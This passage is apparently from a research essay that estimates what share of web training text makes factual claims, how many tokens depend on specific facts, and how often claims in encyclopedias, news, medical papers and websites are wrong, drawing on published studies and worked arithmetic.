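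Johnson and colleagues measured features of storytelling rather than factual claims, and the proportion of factual sentences may vary less within a format than these features do. Some of the features are still relevant. Most web text has at least some grounding in time and place, because dates and place names are so common, while features that need a character with thoughts and feelings mostly scored near the bottom of the scale. This is roughly what one would expect if much of the web describes the world outside its authors' minds. These results can't be used to estimate the share of all web text that does so, because the researchers drew three quarters of their passages from those that an earlier classifier had rated as likely to be narrative. Grounding in time and place also doesn't show that a text is factual, since a novel set in Paris in 1920 is firmly grounded in both.

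### From pages to sentences

The most direct sentence-level count comes from *FactAppeal* (Mor-Lan, Sheafer and Shenhav, 2025). Annotators marked the factual claims, whether or not they were true, in 3,226 sentences from English-language news articles published between 2020 and 2022. More than 80% of the sentences contained at least one.

Their rules exclude questions, pleas and commands, such as a request to sign a petition. They also exclude sentences that mainly express a value judgement, such as a statement that certain people should have had nothing to do with an investigation, and sentences that mainly convey a personal experience or feeling. Together, the excluded sentences make up less than a fifth of the news sentences.

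Quotations make the figure harder to interpret. One of the sentences reports Elon Musk as saying that the Starship rocket will one day land on Mars. Mor-Lan and colleagues count this as a factual claim because it states that Musk made the remark. The quoted words therefore depend on what Musk said, and predicting them requires no knowledge of the rocket's prospects. Much news consists of reports like this one.

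A stricter classification gives a lower figure. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) uses 3,575 news sentences that experts had labelled as factual, mixed or the writer's opinion, with five votes per sentence. Of these, 1,646 were factual (46%), 1,043 mixed (29%) and 886 opinion (25%). The sentences come from eight outlets, some left- or right-leaning, and cover 20 topics including #metoo, so they may well contain more opinion than ordinary news does. The two studies are closer than they appear, because a sentence that combines a claim with an opinion could easily pass the test in *FactAppeal*, and adding the mixed sentences to the factual ones gives 75%.

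Some words in a factual sentence are not part of its claim. Mor-Lan and colleagues had two annotators label the same 1,705 words to check their agreement. Both annotators placed about 65% of the words in the same type of claim (with or without a cited source), and at most 88% were in a claim according to at least one of them. These totals assume that neither annotator gave a word both labels. The remaining words include phrases such as "a witness said" and sentences with no claim. Counting every token in a factual sentence therefore overstates how much text makes up the claims.

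There seem to be no comparable counts for blogs, product pages or forum threads. Work on claim detection, which trains software to find statements for fact-checkers, has mostly used other kinds of text. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) had people label sentences in answers written by an AI system. It compares several programs, one of which separates factual claims from opinions and from non-claims such as questions and commands. It also distinguishes finding verifiable statements from ranking them by how much they deserve checking. A count of claims worth checking would be far too low for this section, because it would omit statements no fact-checker would bother with, such as "Nairobi is the capital of Kenya".

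*An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025) describes an earlier scheme with seven types of claim, including predictions and personal experience. A prediction about next year's school funding will turn out true or false, but the outcome can't have influenced what the author wrote because it hadn't happened yet. The example of personal experience is "I can't save for a deposit." This is also true or false, and would be even if someone else said it about the speaker, but nobody can check it from public information.

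Whether such statements count as factual claims matters little for news but a great deal for blogs. Mor-Lan and colleagues would exclude them, while the definition used here includes many of them. They are also odd facts for a model to learn from. People are usually right about whether they went to the beach on Saturday, so fact and belief hardly ever differ, and nothing else in the corpus is likely to mention the trip.

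### What a page label hides

The following paragraph is invented, but a classifier would have no trouble recognising it as part of a personal blog:

> We finally climbed Arthur's Seat on Sunday. It is 251 metres high and is the remains of an extinct volcano. My knees hurt the whole way up. The view beats anything in London. Start before nine if you want the top to yourselves. Has anyone tried it in snow?

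The sentence about the volcano, which would fit in an encyclopedia, has 13 of the paragraph's 48 words (27%). The opening sentence is also true or false regardless of who says it, and including it raises the total to 20 words (42%). The rest is a complaint, an opinion, a piece of advice and a question.

The label "personal blog" doesn't separate the height of the hill from the complaint about the knees, so anyone classifying text by format has to count both as factual or leave both out. Personal blogs make up nearly 23% of the corpus, so this choice would change an estimate for the whole web by as much as 23 percentage points.

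Counting sentences would also give a different answer from counting words. Only one of the six sentences (17%) states a public fact, but it is the longest. If factual sentences tend to be longer than questions and exclamations, they will make up a larger share of tokens than of sentences.

The count of factual sentences is too broad in its treatment of quotations, but it can also be too narrow for some purposes when applied to formats in the mainly factual group. The recipe line "whisk two eggs, then fold in the flour" contains no factual claim under the rules of *FactAppeal*, because both clauses are instructions. Yet those instructions depend heavily on how cakes behave in an oven.

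### A range for the whole corpus

An estimate needs a share of factual text for each group of formats. For the mainly factual group, a reasonable low figure is 60%, which comes from counting all the factual sentences and half of the mixed ones under the stricter news labels. The high figure is 85%, slightly above the minimum in *FactAppeal*, to allow for reference articles and tables that contain less opinion than news. Using these figures assumes that they also apply to tutorials and academic papers, and that shares of news sentences can be treated as shares of tokens.

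The range for the mixed group, 25% to 60%, is based only on judgement. The low end would be reasonable if most blogs resembled the paragraph above and only public facts counted. The high end would be reasonable if reports of everyday events also counted, and if product pages and listings consisted largely of specifications, names and prices. The last group matters so little that a rough range of 0 to 20% is enough.

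| Group | Share of corpus | Factual text, low | Factual text, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly factual | 35% | 60% | 85% |
| Mixed | 60% | 25% | 60% |
| Mostly not factual | 5% | 0% | 20% |
| Whole corpus | 100% | 36% | 67% |

On these assumptions, between a third and two thirds of the tokens in crawled web text are in sentences that make a factual claim. The share of tokens that depend on the facts is much smaller, because most of the words in these sentences would be the same whatever the facts were. A claim about the height of a hill, for example, contains many words besides the number.

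The range depends little on how well the classifier sorts pages. Using the 42% from the register counts instead of 35%, and subtracting the difference from the mixed formats, would raise the middle of the range by only about two percentage points. The mixed formats account for around two thirds of the gap between the low and high totals, so labelling a few thousand sentences from blogs and product pages would narrow the range more than a better classifier could.

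## How many tokens in a factual passage turn on the fact

A fact token is a token that would have to change if the fact it states were different. An encyclopedia article could open with the sentence "Charles Darwin was an English naturalist who was born in Shrewsbury in 1809." If we count each word as one token, four of the 13 clearly qualify: "English", "naturalist", "Shrewsbury" and "1809". Predicting the other nine takes hardly any knowledge of Darwin. The article's title gives his name. Encyclopedia biographies usually open with nationality and occupation and often go on to the place and date of birth, so a model trained on thousands of other biographies would predict "who was born in" or something close to it. Most of the remaining words can be predicted from grammar.

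The boundary between fact tokens and other tokens isn't perfectly sharp. "Was" would be "is" if Darwin were still alive, and "an" would be "a" if he had been Scottish. Knowing his nationality makes "an" slightly easier to predict, and seeing "an" makes "English" slightly easier to predict. Some fact tokens also need little additional knowledge. If a sentence gives Napoleon's birthplace as "Ajaccio, Corsica", anyone who knows where Ajaccio is can predict "Corsica". Counting the dates, names and other values in a text is still a reasonable way to estimate how much of it depends on facts. Researchers have now done this for billions of tokens, though for a different purpose.

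### Moving the facts into a database

In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) wanted to train models that look facts up instead of memorising them, so they first had to find the facts. They defined a fact as an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birth date, and August 15, 1769. They left common knowledge, such as Napoleon having had a mother, for the model to learn in the usual way.

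The researchers first had GPT-4o annotate a small set of Wikipedia and other passages by placing a database query just before each value. Because GPT-4o could see the whole passage, some of its queries relied on later text, and a model that predicts text from left to right could not have written them. To remove these queries, the researchers briefly trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the annotations and discarded the queries whose entity or relation it predicted least well. They then trained a fresh copy of the same model on about 2,000 cleaned passages and used it to annotate the rest of their Wikipedia text. This produced 54.6 million triplets of entity, relation and value, which became the database.

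In the annotated text, each value appears twice. After "Napoleon was born on" comes a query for Napoleon's birth date, then the database's answer, and then the original words giving the date. The training loss is the usual one with some tokens left out:

L = −Σ log p(token | everything before it),

where the sum skips the database's answers and the marker that closes each lookup. The model must still predict the date in the sentence itself, but the answer is now a few tokens back and the model only has to copy it. Training no longer rewards the model for storing the date. It rewards the model for recognising that a date is coming and asking for the right one.

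Zhao and colleagues trained four models this way, with 124 million to 382 million parameters, and paired each with a standard model trained on the same text without lookups. They compared the models' perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average loss in bits. It can be read as the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. When the lookup models wrote their own queries, their perplexity on unseen Wikipedia text was 1.98 points lower on average than the standard models'. It was also lower on a stricter measure that included the loss from predicting the queries.

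The effect on accuracy was larger. The models wrote short biographies, and the researchers checked each claim against a trusted source. For the largest model, database lookups raised the share of supported claims from 14.0% to 31.9%. With the database switched off, the same model's share was 12.8%. Llama 2 7B, which has about 18 times as many parameters, scored 34.0%.

These results suggest that specific facts can be separated fairly cleanly from what else a model learns. In a smaller test on profiles of invented authors, leaving the values out of the loss kept the model from learning them but did not significantly change its loss on other tokens. The largest lookup model also did as well as its standard counterpart on five tests of general language understanding, averaging 37.8% against 37.7%. This is limited evidence, because guessing would score 30.7%, which left little room for the scores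 to fall.

The database contains whatever the articles say, including their mistakes, so the experiment identifies tokens that depend on an article's claims, true or false.

### From triplets to a density

Zhao and colleagues describe their corpus as about 3 billion tokens, so with 54.6 million triplets there is one for every 55 tokens. Assuming a value takes three to five tokens on average, between 5% and 9% of the tokens are fact tokens. Individual values vary in length. "American" is usually a single token, while a full date takes about five tokens in some models' vocabularies and about ten in those that split numbers into single digits.

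This density is almost certainly an underestimate. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same research group, reported that the original pipeline cut off every document after 1,024 tokens and so lost about half the available text. If the triplets came from only 1.5 billion tokens, there was one for every 27 tokens. The database may also have stored a fact only once when several articles stated it, in which case the text contained more values than were counted.

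Feldman and colleagues annotated the full articles with an improved version of the original method and found about 145 million triplets. They also tried a looser definition that counts any short stretch of text that answers a question about the world as a fact, even if it doesn't fit the pattern of entity, relation and value. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked such stretches in 60,000 documents, and a small model trained on these marked the rest. It found about 240 million in Wikipedia, including repetitions, because the researchers stored every marked stretch separately.

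They then applied the looser definition to 90 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages that a classifier had rated as educational. The combined database had about 2.2 billion entries. Wikipedia accounted for 240 million of them, so nearly 2 billion came from the web pages.

| Text and method | Values | Tokens of text | Tokens per value | Fact tokens, at 3 to 5 per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
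| Wikipedia, Zhao and colleagues, as reported | 54.6 million | 3 billion | 55 | 5–9% |
| The same, allowing for the lost half | 54.6 million | 1.5 billion | 27 | 11–18% |
| Wikipedia, triplets, Feldman and colleagues | 145 million | 3 billion | 21 | 14–24% |
| Wikipedia, looser definition | 240 million | 3 billion | 12.5 | 24–40% |
| Educational web pages, looser definition | 1.96 billion | 90 billion | 46 | 7–11% |

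The count depends heavily on the definition of a fact. On the same articles, the looser definition gives about 65% more values than the triplets. The kind of text affects the count even more. Under the same definition and with the same model marking the values, Wikipedia has nearly four times as many per token as the educational web pages, so an estimate for the web extrapolated from Wikipedia would be far too high.

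The figure for web pages covers all their text, including sentences that make no factual claim. The density in factual sentences alone depends on what share of the text they make up. If that share is between 60% and 85%, the range used earlier for mainly factual formats, then fact tokens make up about 8% (6.5% divided by 0.85) to 18% (10.9% divided by 0.6) of the tokens in those sentences. This assumes that nearly all the marked values are in factual sentences, which seems safe.

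All of these counts are biased towards facts that can be stated as a name, a date or a short phrase. In "water expands when it freezes", the word "expands" would have to change if water behaved differently, but there is no obvious entity to look up. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that facts about entities are only a subset of factual knowledge. Omitting general facts like this one may matter less than it seems, because they appear in so many forms that a model could learn them from common usage. But they are still facts, and text about science or cooking contains many of them.

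### The share of the loss

Fact tokens probably account for a larger share of the loss than of the tokens, because they are harder to predict. Suppose a predictor knows only that Darwin was a nineteenth-century naturalist and can narrow his year of birth to 64 equally likely years. It loses six bits on "1809". On "born", after "who was", it might lose less than one. If fact tokens make up a fraction f of a text and each costs k times as much as an average token of any other kind, their share of the loss is

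fk / (fk + 1 − f).

When f is 10%, that tenth of the tokens accounts for 25% of the loss if k is 3 and 36% if k is 5.

There seems to be no published measurement of k. The nearest evidence is from *SH2* (2024), which found that the words a model gives the lowest probabilities are mostly content words, which usually carry factual information, and less often conjunctions, determiners and prepositions. But a word can be hard to predict without stating a fact. In "The view beats anything in London", "London" is hard to guess because the writer could have chosen any city.

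Retrieval offers a more direct test. If a model predicts a token much better when it has a relevant passage to consult, it was probably missing some information. *Decoupled Context Processing for Context Augmented Language Modeling* (Li, Guo and Kumar, 2022) compares models of the same size trained with and without retrieved passages on C4, a large collection of web pages. The comparison excludes examples in which the passage shared more than eight consecutive tokens with the text to be predicted, since a model could have copied the overlapping text. Nouns and numbers gained the most from retrieval, followed by adjectives and verbs. Prepositions and conjunctions gained much less. But Li and colleagues point out that words like "the" and "to" still make up a significant part of the total loss because there are so many of them.

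The gains from retrieval can't all come from supplying facts. A retrieved cake recipe makes "flour" easier to predict in another recipe, mainly by showing what sort of words to expect. In an example from *REPLUG* (2023), retrieval seems more likely to have supplied missing knowledge. With a relevant document, GPT-2's perplexity on the rare name "Li Bai" improved by 15%, while most other tokens in the passage changed by less than 5%. But this is a single example, which the researchers picked from cases where retrieval had helped.

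*KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) examined a retrieval method that adjusts a model's predictions using the words that followed similar passages in a stored text. The method lowers average perplexity, but it improved the prediction for only 42% of tokens and worsened it for the other 58%. The average gain must have been larger than the average loss, as one would expect if retrieval greatly improved predictions for a minority of tokens. But 42% is far more than any plausible share of fact tokens in ordinary text, so a token that benefits from retrieval isn't necessarily a fact token.

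The database experiments come closer to isolating facts, because the database returns only short values without surrounding text. Feldman and colleagues tested models on articles from Simple English Wikipedia. At 360 million parameters, the standard model had a perplexity of 14.0 and the model with database lookup had 10.5, which is a drop from 3.81 to 3.39 bits per token, or 11%. At 135 million parameters, perplexity fell from 14.4 to 11.8, or about 7% in bits per token.

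Around a tenth of a small model's loss on encyclopedia text therefore seems to come from facts that it had not memorised and could have looked up. This rough estimate could be too high because it leaves out the loss from predicting when a lookup will happen, or too low because it includes lookups that returned the wrong answer. Some of the gain may also have come from capacity that the model no longer used to store facts.

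The loss that remains after training also understates how much learning facts reduced the loss. Once a model has memorised that Darwin was born in 1809, its loss on the year falls from six bits to almost zero, but its final average loss doesn't show that reduction. To measure the full reduction from learning facts, researchers would have to compare a model that knew every fact in the corpus with one that knew none but was otherwise just as good. The lookup experiments only approximate this comparison, since their standard models had already learned many of the facts.

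### Which tokens repay the effort

A fact that saves six bits may still be a poor use of a model's limited capacity. A rule of grammar helps with nearly every sentence, while Darwin's birth year helps only in text that mentions it. Zhao and colleagues similarly distinguish common knowledge, which applies in many contexts, from specific facts, which don't transfer and take up a disproportionate amount of memory. They compare their result to Rho-1, a 2024 study which found models improve when training concentrates on the more informative tokens.

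More recent work has continued in this direction by supplying facts instead of training the model to store them. In *Search From the Start* (2026), researchers took text from Wikipedia and a collection of educational web pages, inserted web searches and retrieved evidence that helps predict what comes next, and pretrained models on the result. These models did better than standard models trained with the same amount of computation, and kept an advantage after both received further training with searches. The paper argues that a model has to memorise facts it can't infer from general patterns, and that this is especially hard for small models.

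Kulveit objects that a bounded system has to use its resources where they reduce the loss most. A small model may gain more from learning how biographies usually go than from learning any particular birth date, even though the date is the token with the highest loss in the sentence. A larger model can learn both. The number of fact tokens in a corpus therefore limits how much factual knowledge training can reward, but a given model may learn much less.

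### When the document has already given the answer

A model needs prior knowledge of a fact only the first time a document depends on it. If an article gives Darwin's birth year in its opening sentence and again in a caption, the model can copy the second date from the first. It can also work out some values from earlier ones. If the article has said that Darwin was born in February 1809 and died in April 1882, the model can predict his age at death, 73, by subtraction.

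The repeated year still counts as a fact token, since it would have to change if Darwin had been born in a different year. But knowing the fact no longer makes the token much easier to predict. The loss on the year might be six bits where it first appears and close to zero in the caption. As with the Great Wall myth, this is true even if the article has the year wrong, because the author will probably repeat the mistake.

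Language models do rely on earlier text in this way. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, trained models on English Wikipedia and tested them with prompts that stated a falsehood and then began the same sentence again. A prompt might read "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is". Early in training, the model repeated the false answer in 58% to 78% of cases, depending on how often the training text mentioned the subject together with the true answer and with the false one. After about one pass through the data, it repeated the false answer less when the subject and the true answer often appeared together. So facts a model has learned can compete with the text in its prompt, especially when those facts are familiar.

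The retrieval experiment by Li and colleagues supports the same conclusion for ordinary web text. A retrieved passage helped most with tokens that appeared in it but not in the text the model had already seen, because it had less to add when a word had already appeared.

How often facts repeat is harder to establish. Gottesman and colleagues found 400 million mentions of people, places and other entities in 3.6 billion tokens of Wikipedia, or one for every nine tokens. Of these, 115 million were hyperlinks, and Wikipedia's guidelines recommend linking only the first mention in an article. If editors linked every first mention and no others, about seven in ten mentions would be repeats, but editors leave many first mentions unlinked.

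Facts surely repeat less often than names do. An article on Darwin may refer to him hundreds of times, by name or as "he", but give his year of birth only two or three times. Each reference to him counts as an entity mention, but hardly any are fact tokens. The seven-in-ten figure is therefore better treated as an upper limit for facts.

The number of tokens that depend on the fact also varies with how much preceding text the model is given. Li and colleagues gave their models at most 448 tokens, so the models could not copy a date from 600 tokens earlier. Current models can process far longer passages, so more of the facts they predict will already have appeared in their context.

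If a quarter to a half of fact tokens repeat or follow from something earlier in the document, the range for factual sentences on the web falls from 8–18% to about 4–14%. This is the share of tokens in those sentences that a predictor could not get right without knowing a specific fact that the page has not already supplied.

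## How often the claims in training text are wrong

The error rate of a body of text is the share of its factual claims that are false. It partly determines how often the truth and people's beliefs lead to different predictions. No one seems to have published an error rate for a whole pretraining corpus. Some researchers have checked small samples of claims from Wikipedia, newspapers and medical papers, and others have graded whole websites for reliability.

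Their results look further apart than they are, because they count different things. Suppose a newspaper story makes 50 claims, each with a 2% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, about 64% of such stories will contain at least one error, even though 98% of the claims are true.

### Using disagreement to find errors

Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, took a random sample of 700 atomic facts from the English Wikipedia of November 2024. An atomic fact is a short statement that gives one piece of information and makes sense on its own. A system built on a language model searched the rest of Wikipedia for passages that conflicted with each fact. The system flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed that 23 of them contradicted something else in Wikipedia, a rate of 3.3%, plus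 or minus 1.7 percentage points at 99% confidence.

The researchers also collected 331 contradictions from prominent articles. For example, the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer listed his colleague Lúcio Costa as 29 in 1936, but the article on Costa gave his birth date as 27 February 1902, which would make him 34. Conflicting numbers were the most common problem, at 55% of the collection, and in 23% of all cases the two numbers differed by one.

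The contradiction rate is higher than the error rate for two reasons. First, at least one of the statements about Costa must be wrong, but the method counts whichever one is in the sample. If the researchers had drawn Costa's date of birth, it would have counted as contradicted even if it was right. Second, in about a tenth of the larger collection, the two passages defined a term differently, so perhaps neither was false.

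Other effects make it lower. A false statement doesn't count if nothing else in Wikipedia contradicts it, and the system can miss contradictions that do exist. (On a test set made up mostly of suspicious-looking facts, its verdicts matched people's only 69% of the time.)

A simple model gives an idea of the size of these effects. Suppose each statement has a probability e of being wrong, a share r of facts appear in exactly one other place, and the system finds a share d of the contradictions. A contradiction arises when either of the two statements is wrong, so the measured rate is roughly

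c ≈ 2erd.

If every fact appears twice and the system finds every contradiction, a contradiction rate of 3.3% means an error rate of about 1.6%. If only half the facts appear twice and the system finds 70% of the contradictions, the error rate is about 4.7%. The rate would be higher still if even fewer facts appeared twice, which is quite possible for obscure subjects.

Semnani and colleagues also report rates by subject, including 5.6% for mathematics and 17.7% for history. All the subject rates they mention are well above the overall rate of 3.3%, which is hard to reconcile. An appendix describes the subject figures as covering "potentially inconsistent" claims, so they may include many false alarms. History plausibly contains more errors than mathematics, but we can't tell from these figures how many more.

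A much larger project at Google used disagreement to grade websites. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) started with 2.8 billion facts that 16 programs had extracted from more than two billion web pages. Each fact was a triplet like those in Zhao and colleagues' database, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). The researchers wanted to measure how often each website gave the correct value, but they had no list of correct values for most of the facts.

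The method estimates how accurate each source is and which values are true together. It first assumes that every source has the same accuracy, 0.8 by default. It uses these accuracies to weight the sources' votes on each fact and work out which value is probably true. It then re-estimates each source's accuracy from how many of its values now look true, and repeats these steps until the estimates barely change.

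The main difficulty was that the programs often misread the pages. In an example from the paper, four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan and two don't mention it. Five programs of varying quality read these eight pages and, between them, report each nationality 12 times. The method therefore also estimates how reliable each program is, so that it can attribute an error to an unreliable program instead of the page.

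The researchers obtained scores for 5.6 million websites. The most common score was about 0.8, and 52% of the sites scored higher. Taken literally, these scores would mean that nearly half of the sites got at least a fifth of their facts wrong, which is hard to believe. The most common score was also the default starting value, so it may partly reflect that choice. The data were also extremely noisy. Only 20% of the extracted facts that the researchers could compare with Freebase, a large public database, matched it, and earlier work by the same group had found that extraction errors were far more common than errors on the pages.

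The scores are probably better at ranking sites than at measuring error rates. The researchers checked ten facts from each of 100 sites that scored above 0.9. They rejected 15 of the sites because the facts were trivial, off-topic or badly extracted, and apparently none because too many were false. All 15 gossip sites they looked at scored in the bottom half.

Stock prices and flight times are easier to audit, because they can usually be compared with an authoritative source. In *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2015) collected data on 1,000 stocks from 55 websites in July 2011 and on 1,200 flights from 38 websites that December. They chose these subjects because they expected the data to be clean. They checked 200 of the stocks against the majority value from five leading financial sites, and 100 of the flights against the airlines' own websites. They ignored small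 differences, such as ten minutes in a flight time.

The stock sites were right 86% of the time on average, and the flight sites were right 80% of the time. Accuracy ranged from 54% to 97% for the stock sites, except for one that had stopped updating its prices weeks earlier and scored 6%. The flight sites ranged from 43% to 99%.

Many of the disagreements came from ambiguity rather than error. In a small sample checked by hand, 52% of the inconsistencies about stocks arose because sites meant different things by the same term or symbol. A dividend, for example, can cover a quarter or a year. Another 34% came from old data. About a third of the inconsistencies about flights also came from differences in meaning, such as whether a plane departs when it leaves the gate or when it takes off. If wrong values have the same causes as inconsistencies in general, removing the ambiguous cases leaves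 error rates of about 7% for stocks and 13% for flights.

These figures apply directly to very little training text. Many such pages appear only when someone fills in a form, so a crawler would miss them. But the study does support the earlier assumption that a site's reliability persists, at least from day to day. For about 60% of the sites in each group, the standard deviation of daily accuracy over the month was below five percentage points.

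### Checking claims against their sources

Since 1936, researchers in the United States have audited newspapers by sending stories to the people cited in them and asking them to point out any errors. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) extended the method to Europe and compared the results with an earlier American survey. The people cited reported at least one factual error in 48% of 3,287 American stories, 60% of 504 Swiss stories and 52% of Italian stories, though only 15% of the people contacted in Italy replied.

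In the American stories, the most common factual errors were misquotations, which affected 21% of stories, followed by wrong headlines (15%) and wrong numbers (13%). Wrong names affected 3% and wrong dates 2%. People did not consider most of the errors serious, rating them 2.8 on average on a scale from 1 to 7.

The people cited in a story are not neutral judges of its accuracy. Some may regret what they said and call it a misquotation, and earlier studies found that reporters often insisted the story was right. But the people cited can report errors only in the parts of a story they know about. A small Irish study avoided some of these problems by having researchers check the facts themselves. They found errors in 29 of 54 newspaper items (54%), close to the rate reported by people cited in other countries.

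Converting these figures into an error rate per claim requires the number of errors and the number of claims in each story. A Slate article about the American research reports that about 69% of 3,600 people completed the survey, and that they found 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories. That is about 1.05 errors per story reviewed, including stories with none. Jonathan Stray reproduces a table in which the largest American survey found 1.36 errors per story and at least one error in 61% of stories. These higher figures may include statements that people considered misleading but technically correct.

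The number of claims in a text, and therefore its error rate, depends on how finely one divides the text. If a 400-word story has 20 sentences and each counts as one claim, one error per story is an error rate of 5%. But software used by Semnani and colleagues divided 10,000 short Wikipedia passages into 89,300 atomic facts, about nine per passage. At that density, a 400-word story would contain about 100 facts, and one error would be a rate of 1%. News probably contains fewer facts per word than an encyclopedia, so the true rate is likely between 1% and 5%.

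Errors also seem to cluster in these stories. If 1.05 errors per story were scattered at random, about 65% of stories would contain at least one. Only 49% did, so the flawed stories tended to have more than one. Burns's argument that models will represent truth depends on such clustering. Some of it could arise because longer stories have more room for errors, or because some people are pickier than others. The evidence is still useful because people with direct knowledge judged the claims to be false.

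According to Slate, only 23 of the 1,220 flawed stories led to a correction, so a corpus that includes the newspaper's archive will contain far more mistakes than corrections.

Scientific papers cite their evidence, so readers can check each claim against the paper it relies on. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that checked about 32,000 claims in the medical literature this way. They estimated that 16.9% of the claims were inaccurate in some way and that 8.0% seriously misrepresented the cited paper. The error rate had not improved since the 1980s.

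The errors vary widely in importance. In a minor case, a paper referred to "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. In a major one, a paper stated that people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, have an intact immediate memory span, but cited sources that didn't mention the syndrome.

The total error rate also depends on how researchers count. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), an earlier analysis by the same two researchers, estimated it at 25.4%. Some of the studies they combined gave only the number of references checked, although a paper often uses one reference to support more than one claim. The later analysis therefore estimated the number of claims. When Baethge and Jergas applied this method to the 28 studies in their earlier analysis, the rate fell to 17.0%.

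These totals measure whether a source supports a claim, but an unsupported claim can still be true. The statement about Korsakoff's syndrome, for example, might be correct even though its citations are useless. Many of the studies also count it as an error when a paper cites a review instead of the original research, though this doesn't affect whether the claim is true. A claim can also match its source and still be false because the source was wrong. The share of false claims in medical papers could therefore be above or below 8%. It may well be lower for claims about established facts and higher for new findings, which later research can overturn.

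### Ratings of whole websites

Checking claims one at a time is slow, so most research on misinformation rates whole sources. Researchers often start with ratings from *Media Bias/Fact Check*, a website that grades news outlets. *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* (2025) relied mainly on these ratings to select 1,003 unreliable news sites, 1,012 of mixed reliability, and 2,061 reliable ones. The unreliable group includes pseudoscience sites, state propaganda outlets such as rt.com, and partisan sites with poor records on accuracy.

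About a quarter of these sites are unreliable, but the share for all online news may be different, because raters choose which sites to grade and have good reason to look for bad ones. Lists of bad sites also have little overlap. *CRED-1* (2026) merged one list of 825 domains with another of 2,040 and found only 193 in both. A total based on a single list would probably miss many sites that other raters would include.

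Reliability estimates also depend on how researchers collect links. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (2026) uses a dataset of 11,520 news domains that combines ratings from six databases into a score between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.59 for a sample of domains from the messaging service Telegram, while the most common domains on Twitter scored between 0.6 and 1.0.

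Measuring what people read and watch gives quite a different result. In *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem*, Allen, Howland and colleagues (2020) used records of television, computer and phone use from large panels of Americans for 2016 to 2018. The average adult spent about 460 minutes a day on media. Only 0.15% of that, or about 40 seconds, went to 98 websites that researchers, fact-checkers and journalists had identified as sources of fake, low-quality or extremely partisan news.

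Those 40 seconds were about 1% of the time people spent on news each day, but most of that time was television, which a text corpus doesn't contain. They were about 7% of the 9.7 minutes a day people spent on online news. So even with the same measure of attention, the share changes about sevenfold depending on whether television is counted.

The share of attention can't be converted into a share of tokens, because a crawler collects a page once no matter how many people read it. Suppose a popular site publishes 100 stories a day, each with a million readers, and a fringe site publishes 50 stories of the same length, each with a thousand readers. If readers spend the same time on every story, the fringe site gets 0.05% of the reading time but supplies a third of the text.

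Patents are a real example of the same mismatch. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) counted the tokens from different websites in C4, a dataset extracted from an April 2019 web crawl. *BloombergGPT* (2023), a paper about a language model for finance, cites this research and notes that an unusually high fraction of C4 comes from patents. Few people read patents, but a crawler doesn't choose pages by how many people read them.

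Estimating how much training text comes from unreliable sources would require token counts by website. Matching these counts with the ratings of 11,520 news domains would be fairly simple, but nobody seems to have published the resulting share for a recent crawl. C4's filters discard lines without final punctuation, very short documents, pages that are probably not in English and pages with words from a list of obscenities. None of these criteria has much to do with accuracy, so the filters would not have targeted unreliable sites.

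Even a perfect match would cover only part of a corpus, because the ratings are for news sites, and news articles make up about 9% of the crawled text that Wettig and colleagues sorted. Nobody is likely to have rated a personal blog with a few hundred readers.

The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025) counts mentions of medical terms in The Pile, a training corpus that combines web text with selected collections. Most are in research papers and abstracts from PubMed, a medical database. This suggests that a model trained on The Pile would get much of its medical vocabulary from scientists, although a corpus made only from crawled pages could be very different. The count doesn't measure how many of the statements containing these terms are true.

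A source's rating also doesn't measure how many of its sentences are false. An unreliable site that invents a story about a senator will usually get the senator's name, party and state right, because otherwise nobody would believe the story. The newspaper surveys found that reliable outlets often make mistakes. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses false or misleading information from generally reliable sources.

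Most of the false claims in news text could come from reliable sites. Suppose unreliable sites supply 5% of the news claims in a corpus and get 20% of them wrong, while reliable sites supply the rest and get 2% wrong. The overall error rate is then 2.9%, and about two thirds of the false claims come from reliable sites. Removing every unreliable site would lower the error rate only to 2%.

### Error rates by kind of text

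The table combines measured figures from the studies above with error rates inferred from them. Where the studies give no basis for inference, the error rates are judgements.

| Kind of text | Measured | Error rate per claim | Basis for the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles | 3.3% of facts contradict another passage | 1.5–5% | Inferred from the contradiction rate |
| Newspaper stories | About one factual error per story | 1–5% | Inferred from the number of claims in a story |
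| Medical papers | 8% of cited claims seriously misrepresent the source | 2–8% | Inferred, assuming that many unsupported claims are true |
| Stock and flight listings | 14% and 20% of values differ from the authority | 7–13% | Inferred by removing ambiguous cases |
| Blogs, forums and product pages | No comparable figure | 3–15% | Judgement |
| Unreliable news sites | Ratings of whole sites only | 10–30% | Judgement |

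The range for blogs, forums and product pages matters most, because these formats make up so much of the web. The low end is reasonable if most of their claims are about things the writer knows well, such as a trip last weekend or the weight of a kettle. The high end allows for public facts that people repeat from memory without an editor's check. Checking a few thousand claims from ordinary web pages would be more useful than another audit of Wikipedia.

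Claims that were true when written don't count as errors here, even if they have since gone out of date. For example, a 2012 page may name a prime minister who has since left office, but a model can still predict the name if it can infer the page's date. The stock site that had stopped updating does count as an error, because it presented old prices as current ones.

### How far errors are shared

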